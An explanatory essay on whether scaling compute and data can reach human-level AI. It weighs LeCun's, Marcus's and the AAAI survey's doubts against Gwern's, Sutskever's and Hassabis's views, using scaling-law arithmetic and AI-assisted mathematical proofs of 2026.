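# Can scaling compute and data produce breakthrough AI? The doubters' case and timelines of ten years or longer

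## What the claim says and the terms it depends on

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by using more compute (the calculation used to train or run it), more data and more parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) while keeping the method broadly the same. The idea had its best-known early test in May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on that release, sets out the theory that intelligence needs no intricate design, only simple neural units and learning rules, given enough varied experience and computation. The leading AI companies have kept scaling their models since, but some of the field's best-known researchers think this will not be enough.

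Their case often reaches the public as a single argument, but it contains three claims that need different evidence:

- The timeline claim: human-level AI is ten or more years away.
- The scaling claim: adding compute and data to present methods cannot yield a breakthrough.
- The crowding-out claim: competition over compute and data leaves research on embodied and self-supervised learning with less money, talent and attention than it would otherwise have.

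### Who holds which claim

A forecaster can expect a long timeline without doubting scaling. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median wait of about 20 years for AI that can do all remote work, and a roughly 30% chance of it arriving in ten. Erdil assumes that AI workers will at first need at least as much compute as the brains of the people they replace, and asks when the world's data centres could supply it. At present price trends and with spending of $10 trillion a year, they would reach about 10^26 operations per second in 20 years, around ten times Erdil's estimate for all human brains. In this forecast, the wait is long because revenue and hardware take time to grow, and adding hardware keeps helping throughout.

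A person can doubt that present methods are enough and still expect the missing ideas soon. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" to match the full range of human cognition, but still expected it to get there in five to ten years (Kahn, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, 2026).

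Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, comes closer to the full claim but does not fully hold it. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He also complained that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so that every company did the same thing. His complaint was about a shortage of ideas in general, and he did not single out embodied or self-supervised research as neglected. He forecast a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, which could be sooner or later than the ten years in the claim. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs, also rejects scaling language models as a route to human-level AI. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes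 him describing Silicon Valley as stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging", but he does not commit to a date in either remark.

The crowding-out claim can also be true independently of the scaling claim. Suppose a language-model company hires away half of a university robotics group and buys the chips the group had hoped to rent. The group then has fewer researchers and less computing power than it would have had, even if the company reaches human-level AI four years later. Whether that loss is regrettable depends largely on whether the scaling claim is true.

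The claims partly support each other. If scaling falls short and the research that could replace it lacks funding, a long wait becomes more likely. But that inference needs both premises, plus a reason to think the replacement would still be slow to arrive after funding shifted to it.

### How a model learns

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes parameters as numerical knobs that set the strength of the connections between a model's units. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training data is what the model learns from, and developers measure text data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that for the transformer, the standard design of language model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens. A developer with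 a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. Gwern puts GPT-3's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a language model reads an enormous body of text and tries to predict each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, perhaps taking thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. That score is then used as the training signal for every step. The method suits programming and mathematics because software can check the answers. Based on Twitter posts, Sutskever thought that by late 2025 companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

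That shift makes the phrase "present methods" ambiguous. If it means pretraining alone, the claim that present methods will not reach human-level AI is fairly modest, and many people inside the leading companies could agree with it. The claim is much stronger if the phrase also covers reinforcement learning and whatever else the companies adopt next. Sutskever was unsure whether a more productive way of training would count as scaling or simply as a better use of the same computers.

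"Self-supervised learning" causes even more confusion. It means training a model to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest, without labels written by people. For example, a model can be trained to predict the next word of a sentence, with the text supplying the correct answer. Language models are pretrained this way, so the most heavily funded systems in AI are also the largest use of self-supervised learning so far. LeCun recalls in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, that he had advocated the method for years and did not expect it to succeed mainly in language.

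The dispute is over what a model should predict and from which data, since scaling has clearly not left self-supervised learning as a whole short of resources. A language model chooses the next token from a fixed list and can assign a probability to every entry. Video has no such list of possible next frames, so LeCun proposes predicting an abstract summary of what comes next and ignoring the details that can't be foreseen. Researchers who take this approach usually want a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often given an action, and that a machine can use for planning.

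In embodied learning, the learner also acts, through a real or simulated body, and senses the results. A robot arm that pushes a cup and records it tipping over gathers data that no text archive contains, and its next observation depends on its action. Both embodied learning and world models are compatible with scaling. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer, which also quotes the head of one world-model company comparing today's world models to GPT-2. These models will need far more data to make an improvement like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

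### The scaling law

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the errors of models of different sizes. In its simplest form:

error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

Error here usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts data it did not see in training. The floor is the error that would remain no matter how much compute was used. The constant a sets the size of the gap above the floor, and the exponent b sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute increases.

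Multiplying compute by k shrinks the gap to k^(−b) of its former size, so halving the gap takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute. That factor is 1,024 when b = 0.1 and about ten when b = 0.3. Each further halving requires the same factor again, so cutting the gap to a quarter takes about a million times the compute when b = 0.1 and about a hundred times when b = 0.3.

| Exponent b | Compute needed to halve the gap | Gap left after ten times the compute |
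|---|---|---|
| 0.073 | about 13,000 times | 85% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 79% |
| 0.144 | about 120 times | 72% |
| 0.17 | about 59 times | 68% |
| 0.3 | about 10 times | 50% |

Measured exponents tend to fall near the top of the table. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that learn from text and images, reports 0.073 for text and 0.144 for mixed data in models with a separate image-processing component, when the floor is close to zero. Larger exponents often describe the effect of a single resource. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists published estimates of around 0.34 for the number of parameters, but training compute depends on both parameters and data. If the exponent for data were also 0.34, it would be best to increase each in proportion to the square root of compute, and the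 gap would then shrink with compute at an exponent of only 0.17.

For text, the floor is usually interpreted as the unpredictability of language itself. No reader can name the next word of most sentences, so a floor above zero is not a defect in the method. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into uncertainty that more context would remove and uncertainty that would remain. A model cannot complete "my sister's name is" from those words alone, but it can if the name appears earlier in the conversation. Adding parameters and training data lowers neither part of the floor, but giving the model more of the conversation lowers the first.

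The floor is hard to estimate because a change in the floor can be offset by a change in the exponent when the curve is fitted. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results from six models in the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens, and found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The estimate also depends on the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), one standard formula implied a substantial floor for models of computer code, while a rival formula implied a floor near zero. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) fitted a floor to curves whose true floor was zero, and the fitted floor share ranged from 0.01 to 0.98 depending on the shape of the curve. Anyone who offers a fitted floor as proof of a limit therefore has to show that the floor remains when a different formula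 is used.

A scaling law that fits past results well is not guaranteed to hold at larger scales. Zhao treats scaling laws as local descriptions, which can hold over several orders of magnitude and then fail when another input, such as high-quality data, becomes scarce.

### Diminishing returns

People use "diminishing returns" for quite different situations. In the ordinary sense, each further unit of compute reduces error by less than the one before. Every curve of the form above behaves this way from the start, including the one GPT-3 was on, so diminishing returns alone don't show whether a method is still working or has stopped. The doubters can fairly point out that at b = 0.1 a developer may well run out of money, chips or data before reaching a target, but this is a budget limit, which cheaper chips or better algorithms can raise.

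A small fall in error can also make a large difference on a task with many steps. If a task has ten steps and every one must go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 35% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 90% of the time. Conversely, Zhao notes that scores on a multiple-choice test can level off while the underlying loss still improves.

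Scaling fails in a stronger sense if the error floor is above human error on the same task. If people misjudge 5% of the distances in a set of photographs and ever larger models level off at 20%, no budget will close the gap without a change of method. The comparison must use the same measure for both. A floor on next-word prediction isn't enough to show this kind of failure, since people can't predict the next word perfectly either.

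The other way scaling can fail is decline, where larger models make more mistakes than smaller ones. One set of models can show all of these patterns at once. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that most visual questions were already easy or responded to scale, while about a third stayed wrong at every size, and on some of those larger models were further from the right answer. Only a high floor or a decline, not slower gains, shows that scaling fails.

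### What would count as a breakthrough

The scaling claim also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If a scientific result counts, there is already evidence against the claim. Kahn reported in January 2026 that AI systems had begun to solve difficult mathematical problems and tackle unproved conjectures. A doubter could reply that much of the recent progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, as Transformer notes, so the change in method may deserve as much credit as the increase in scale. A doubter could also cite Hassabis, who sets a higher bar, asking for systems that come up with important conjectures of their own.

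A breakthrough could instead mean a useful technology, which would be judged by its economic effects and need not resemble a person. Kahn cites an estimate by Cognizant, a company that sells help with adopting AI, that existing systems could add about $4.5 trillion in US labour productivity if businesses used them properly. In late 2025, Sutskever was struck that models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind.

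The most demanding reading of "breakthrough AI" is human-level ability in the physical world, and it is the one to which embodied research can contribute most. LeCun's examples of what is missing are household robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Erdil's 20-year forecast deliberately excludes these because it covers only work that people can do from home. If an AI could do every remote job by 2035, Erdil's median would prove too long, but robots might still be unable to load a dishwasher.

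## The case that more compute and data will not be enough

Yann LeCun said in a May 2025 interview, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). In Seoul in October 2026, he told an audience that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). At the same event, he said that today's AI only replays knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). So he accepts that LLMs can do new things in some fields.

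The contrast between theorems and housework doesn't show that more compute and data will not be enough. The gap could be closing, or robots could have too little data. The doubters need to explain why more compute and data would leave the gap open, and some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

### A child's eyes and a model's reading

LeCun's best-known argument compares two amounts of data. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, gives the steps. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the text that anyone can get from the public internet. At three bytes per token that comes to 60 to 90 trillion bytes, which LeCun rounds to 10^14. A child, meanwhile, is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years of life, or 11 hours a day, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

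16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

By age four, a child has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes alone as the largest language models process in pretraining. Reading that much text would take a person about 400,000 years, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text holds only a narrow and abstract part of what people know.

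The comparison counts bytes, which measure storage rather than information. By this count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 24,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, and learns next to nothing. Information theory measures a message by the smallest size it can be compressed to without loss, and video compresses much further than text because each frame mostly repeats the one before. If a compressor shrank the child's stream a thousandfold and the text tenfold, the text would end up more than 50 times larger than the stream. Those factors are only illustrative, but they show that compression could easily reverse the comparison.

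LeCun grants that video is redundant but replies that it holds a lot of information about how the world works. Self-supervised learning also needs redundancy, since a model can predict the hidden part of its data only if the rest contains clues to it. Pure random noise can't be compressed, and nobody could learn anything from it. Neither raw bytes nor compressed bytes measure how much there is to learn, so the calculation can't show which source offers more to learn. But it does undercut the assumption that a model trained on the whole internet must have had more experience than a small child.

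Children born blind raise a different difficulty, because they receive no visual data and still learn to talk, reason and find their way around. A doubter can reply that touch, hearing and movement also teach a child about the physical world, but then intelligence does not require the 10^14 bytes of visual data.

The conclusion also applies only to text, and a developer could respond by adding video. LeCun's own team at Meta did so on a large scale. According to the summary reproduced in *AMI not AGI?*, the team's world model, V-JEPA 2, learned from over a million hours of internet video. That is more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model clearly lacks a four-year-old's abilities, so hours of video can't be all that is missing.

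LeCun thinks how a model represents what it sees matters more than how much it sees. He and Randall Balestriero posted a study supporting this view on 29 October 2026. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that they found a small, well-trained model represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. This is evidence that a model's training can matter more than its size. It doesn't show what would happen if someone made the small model 660 times larger and trained it the same way, a test that a supporter of scaling would want to try next.

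Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, emphasizes action. In his view, perception exists to guide movement, and language came late and depends on both. AAAI (2025), the report of a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened on the future of the field, makes a similar argument in its chapter on embodied AI. A system that only watches tends to learn correlations, while one that acts can test its ideas about causes and revise them. A toddler may notice that the lights come on when a parent stands by the door, but learns why by pressing the switch.

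This view challenges LeCun's approach as well as that of the language-model companies. The AAAI chapter holds that passively watching video does not teach an agent how to act, and V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from video, with less than 62 hours of robot recordings added at the end. Still, the chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to machines with human-level physical ability, and it calls a body sufficient for learning about causes but "not strictly necessary".

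### Errors that pile up

In a January 2026 interview with the New York Times, which *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) excerpts, LeCun compared the mistakes that language models make on complex tasks to cars piling up after a collision on a highway. A short calculation lies behind the image. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every step has a probability e of going wrong in a way that ruins the whole answer. The chance of getting through n steps is then:

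chance of success = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step (e) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that errs once in a thousand steps will almost never finish a task of 10,000 steps. But supporters of scaling can also find encouragement in the table. A model is equally likely to succeed or fail at a task of about 0.69/e steps, where e is its error rate per step, so if scaling cuts the error rate to a tenth, the model can manage tasks ten times as long.

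The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but real errors cluster. A model might average a 1% error rate per step over many 100-step tasks but make all its errors in the hardest tenth of them, where it gets 10% of steps wrong. It would complete the other nine-tenths every time, so its success rate would be about 90%, while the formula predicts 37%. For a given average error rate, differences in error rate between tasks never lower the overall success rate and usually raise it.

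The more damaging assumption is that no error can be undone. Let a model find and repair a fraction r of its errors, and let it spoil a fraction f of its correct steps by wrongly "correcting" them. The error rate that matters becomes:

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps, then corrects 90% of those errors without spoiling any correct steps, its error rate falls to 0.1% and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 0.004% to 37%. If it also spoils 1% of its correct steps, its error rate is 1.09%, which is worse than if it hadn't checked at all. Self-correction therefore defeats the argument that errors compound only when the model checks its work well.

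Error checking can be nearly perfect in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the field's most famous open problem. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checkers. If each line were one step in LeCun's formula, an even chance of success would require an error rate of about one in 25 million. Nobody credits language models with that accuracy, but they don't need it because the software rejects a faulty line and the model can try again.

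The accumulating-error argument therefore fails as a general law about language models, but LeCun can still apply it where no checker exists and a mistake is permanent. A robot that drops a glass, for example, can't undo the mistake. In an April 2026 lecture, he complained that almost none of today's agentic systems, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, can predict the consequences of their actions (quoted in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A world model would act as the missing checker by letting the machine predict the result of a possible action and discard a bad plan before moving.

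This version of the argument is narrower and harder to dismiss, but it can also apply to LeCun's remedy. A world model that predicts 50 steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors can accumulate too. LeCun also overstated the case in the January interview when he said that LLMs "absolutely cannot" plan. In early 2025, AAAI was already describing good work on adapting language models to produce plans for robots.

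### What nobody can predict in detail

No model could score every possible next frame of a video the way a language model scores every possible next token. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with over 24,000 digits. LeCun's example, recounted by The Next Web, is a camera panning across a room. The model has no way to determine what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average if it has to predict the next frame pixel by pixel.

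The blur follows from how such a model is scored. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and the model must give each pixel a value from 0 (no ball) to 1 (ball), with the squared error as its penalty. At a pixel that the ball will cover only if it rolls left, a guess of p costs on average:

½(1 − p)² + ½p²

A guess of 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of ½, while a guess of ½ gives ¼, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards predicting two half-visible balls, which will never appear.

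LeCun therefore prefers predicting an abstract summary to predicting pixels. People who drop a bottle know that it will fall and perhaps splash, but they don't try to predict each droplet. He calls predicting pixels a false problem, according to the headline of 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report of his lecture at the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision.

Image and video generators weaken this argument considerably. The blur comes from requiring a single answer and scoring it by squared error, and developers have dropped both. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, would show the ball rolling left in about half of their attempts and right in the rest, with a sharp picture each time. Other systems divide a picture into patches, translate each patch into a token from a fixed list, and predict the tokens one by one. They can do this without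 a list of all possible pictures, just as a language model can write without a list of all possible books.

A doubter can reply that a sharp picture shows only one possible future, and that a robot choosing between actions may need to compare hundreds. Rendering every droplet in each one wastes compute on details that no plan will use. This is a fair objection to the amount of compute required, but it no longer shows that detailed prediction is impossible, and compute gets cheaper. Leaving out detail is also risky, because the model has to learn in training what is safe to ignore. It could easily treat a hairline crack in the bottle as noise, even though the crack may determine whether the bottle breaks.

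### The teenager and the car

Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes LeCun's argument about learning speed. No company has a "level five" car, one that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions, yet driving is something "any teenager can learn in a few hours of practice". "A few hours" is too low. California, for example, requires 50 hours of supervised driving for learners under 18, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 130,000 times that distance on public roads, in addition to their miles in simulation, and they still do not drive everywhere. Much of that distance was ordinary service rather than training, so the true ratio is smaller, but a large gap would remain after almost any correction.

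Language shows a similar gap. A child hears perhaps 100 million words before adolescence, while a model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 200,000 times as much. The child's advantage here can't come from having more language data.

The usual objection is that teenagers have already learned a great deal before their first driving lesson. By 16, they have spent some 80,000 waking hours watching things move, judging distances and steering their bodies around obstacles, which amounts to a very long pretraining. Machines can also learn quickly after pretraining. After its million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 needed only those 62 hours of robot recordings before it could pick up and place objects in two laboratories where the team had collected no training data. This result favours LeCun's kind of model, but it also suggests that a developer can get fast learning by training on a great deal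 of data first, which is close to what the supporters of scaling believe.

Picking up objects is a much narrower skill than driving, though, and the model had over ten times as many hours of video as the teenager has been awake. The human genome holds about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes. That is far too little to store our ancestors' experience, which counts against the view that evolution explains the difference by acting as a further round of pretraining. The genome can, however, carry a good design for a brain that learns. If that design explains the difference, the comparison supports the doubters' view that machines lack a better method of learning, but it doesn't show whether that method is hard to find.

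Inefficient learning matters less when developers can get more data. A company that can record or simulate as many examples as it likes can make up for the inefficiency by spending more money and using more electricity. The inefficiency becomes a barrier when the examples do not exist, as with a rare accident, a newly invented job or a kitchen unlike any in the training data, because the model then has to generalize from the examples it has.

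### Gary Marcus on generalization

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks perform well close to their training data but unreliably further from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the achievement will carry over to other fields. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over several years. No such library exists for medicine or robotics. Marcus adds that the 250,000-page proof has not yet yielded any new techniques or concepts.

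Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison is imperfect because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model, and the parts of the effort specific to mathematics were tools it used. Marcus's explanation of why this happened first in mathematics is stronger. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on formal verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

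LeCun gave the Seoul audience a different explanation. He said that next-word prediction excels on predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most real-world information is much less predictable. That fits routine programming, but a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 150 years hardly seems predictable. Code and mathematics are also alike in that a computer can check the result.

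If language models' success depends on predictability, they should keep failing at physical work however carefully people score it. If their success depends on checking, they should improve wherever someone can build a reliable automatic test. That would include some physical work, since a simulator can test whether a robot arm has put a cup on a shelf. Marcus would answer that good tests are scarce outside mathematics. A simulated kitchen differs from a real one, a software test catches only the failures its author thought of, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. It is an open question how far developers can extend automatic checking, and the scaling claim depends more on that than on any of LeCun's calculations.

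Some doubters are more concerned with invention. 杨 discusses LeCun's remarks alongside a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius. Zahavy proposes letting AI systems run embodied simulations to build some physical intuition before they derive a formula or write code. If Marcus is right that the Riemann proof contains no new concepts, the proof isn't evidence against Zahavy's view, though it does show how much a system can prove without new concepts.

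### The AAAI survey

A survey suggests that many other AI researchers shared LeCun and Marcus's basic doubt in early 2025. The AAAI panel, 24 researchers led by the association's president, Francesca Rossi, surveyed the wider community while preparing its report. In the survey's most quoted result, summarised in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities in all areas.

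The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. A university was the main affiliation for 67%, and 19% worked in corporate research. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. People at the companies that train the largest models were probably a small minority, which could bias the result either way, because they have seen more of what scaling can do but also have more to gain from believing in it.

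The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, since respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. For *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on hype, 36% answered, and 79% of them thought that the public perception of AI did not match reality. The chapter warns that these people selected themselves. If a third of respondents answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would represent about 120 people.

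News outlets changed the question's wording when they reported the result. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* made the question about scaling up large language models, and Fortune (2025) placed the result next to LeCun's remarks about LLMs as apparent support for him. The result does support him on that point, because anyone who doubts every current approach must also doubt language models. But the original, broader wording also covered the world models and video models that existed at the time, including LeCun's. "Unlikely" is also much weaker than LeCun's "never", since someone who sees a one-in-five chance might well choose it.

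The survey's date matters more than any of this. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and published in March 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems was still new. The "current approaches" respondents had in mind mostly predated it. TechSpot took the survey to mean that returns on scaling were diminishing, but those returns have diminished from the start. The answers fairly record what many academics believed about 20 months before the Riemann proof, but they can't show what the same people would say now.

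Of the respondents who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% said that at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that it works by explicit rules and logic. They could now cite Alpöge's proof as a success for combining symbolic and neural systems, since it used Lean, which is symbolic, and Claude, which is a neural network. A supporter of scaling would reply that Claude helped find the proof and Lean only checked it.

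## The case that scaling works, alone or with a few new ideas

In 2020, years before an AI system proved a famous theorem, supporters' best evidence for scaling was GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, but it could do simple sums, translate and unscramble words after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Gwern had expected the gains from size to tail off at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and error was still falling with size along the same curve as for smaller models.

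### Why size might be enough

Gwern's explanation is that models learn shortcuts first and general rules later. A small model can predict the end of "17 + 25 =" by memorizing sums, but memorizing takes more capacity as the number of examples grows. A table of every pair of six-digit numbers would need about 400 billion entries, more than twice as many as GPT-3 has parameters, while the rule for addition takes a few lines. Once the data are varied enough, learning the rule is the most compact way to predict them. Gwern thinks a model can learn how to pick up new tasks for the same reason, if its training data contain enough different ones.

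GPT-3 had only partly learned arithmetic. In OpenAI's own tests it answered about 80% of three-digit additions correctly but only 9% of five-digit ones, and Gwern attributes some of its trouble with arithmetic to how OpenAI split numbers into tokens. The explanation also leaves open how much data a given rule requires, so some rules could need more than anyone will ever collect.

Gwern also thought that method mattered. The essay calls GPT-3's design obsolete and its training crude, and describes models of this kind as a big part of human-level AI but "not the whole picture". Gwern was hopeful because such a crude method had worked so well.

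Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, made a related argument in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then a general method that could use more computing power overtook those programs. Chess researchers had spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions.

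Sutton's lesson is about which kinds of method win as computing gets cheaper. It doesn't imply that a method now in use will win, and Sutton doubts that language models will. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say, without having a goal of their own or finding out from the world whether they were right. Human writing is also a form of built-in human knowledge, and the supply is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

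Reinforcement learning addresses part of this criticism. When a model is trained on whether the programs it writes pass tests, it learns from the consequences of its own actions, and nobody has to write down the right answer first. But the developer still chooses the tasks, and a model's parameters usually stop changing before customers use it, whereas Sutton wants a machine that keeps learning as it works.

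### One or two missing ideas

Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. In the interview with Patel, titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said companies liked scaling because pretraining gave them a recipe. They knew they would get a better model if they put more compute and data into a larger network, whereas they might get nothing from paying researchers to look for something new. But pretraining needs fresh data, which will run out, so he thought AI was going back to research, "just with big computers".

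Sutskever is most concerned that models generalize much worse than people. He compares today's models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever suspects that companies design reinforcement-learning tasks with published tests in mind, which could raise scores more than usefulness.

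Some of the new ideas Sutskever expects would only save compute. One is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well the attempt is going, so the model can learn before it gets a final score. He thinks a model could learn the same things without one, but more slowly. He thinks poor generalization is a more fundamental problem.

Hassabis is considerably more optimistic about scaling than most respondents to the AAAI survey were. He thinks there is a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are missing, which leaves about the same chance that present methods will be enough. In December 2025 he said that companies must push scaling as far as possible, because it will be at least a key part of human-level AI and could be all of it.

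One result from 2026 counts against Sutskever's worry. In 2020, Gwern suggested that tests like François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, might measure flexible ability better than the usual language benchmarks. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, a model plays games it has not seen before and has to work out the rules as it plays. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 99.9%. Practice on similar games could account for some of that score, but a model that could only repeat what it had memorized would do poorly.

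### The theorems of autumn 2026

Between September and early December 2026, AI systems, some with extensive human help, settled five problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve for decades.

The first was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof either that smooth flows always stay smooth or that they can break down, and its rules for a breakdown allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that such a force can drive the fluid's speed to infinity. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent. Understanding AI, the newsletter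 that Williams writes for, reported that OpenAI had spent millions on the problem.

How much people contributed is in dispute. Live Science reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did the difficult work of carrying out a plan that others had already found promising, but they did not find the plan themselves. On 20 November he and Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Terence Tao discusses this proof, which also relied heavily on AI, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

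Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis is about prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate there is off by at most about 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000. Computers can check only individual cases like this one, so a proof is needed to cover every x.

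MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of who did what. He started the work in a simpler setting and steered it towards one that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Williams thinks the finished code is probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written. On the day of the announcement, Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) pointed out that Lean can confirm that the steps are valid, but experts must make sure that the theorem in the code is the one everybody cares about. The next day, two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the code as a proof of the classical conjecture.

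Marcus's view of the Riemann proof, that a person led the way and no new concepts came out of it, is harder to apply to the remaining results. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible. For example, a method from the 1990s divides a network into two groups and guarantees at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links between them. The proof shows that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

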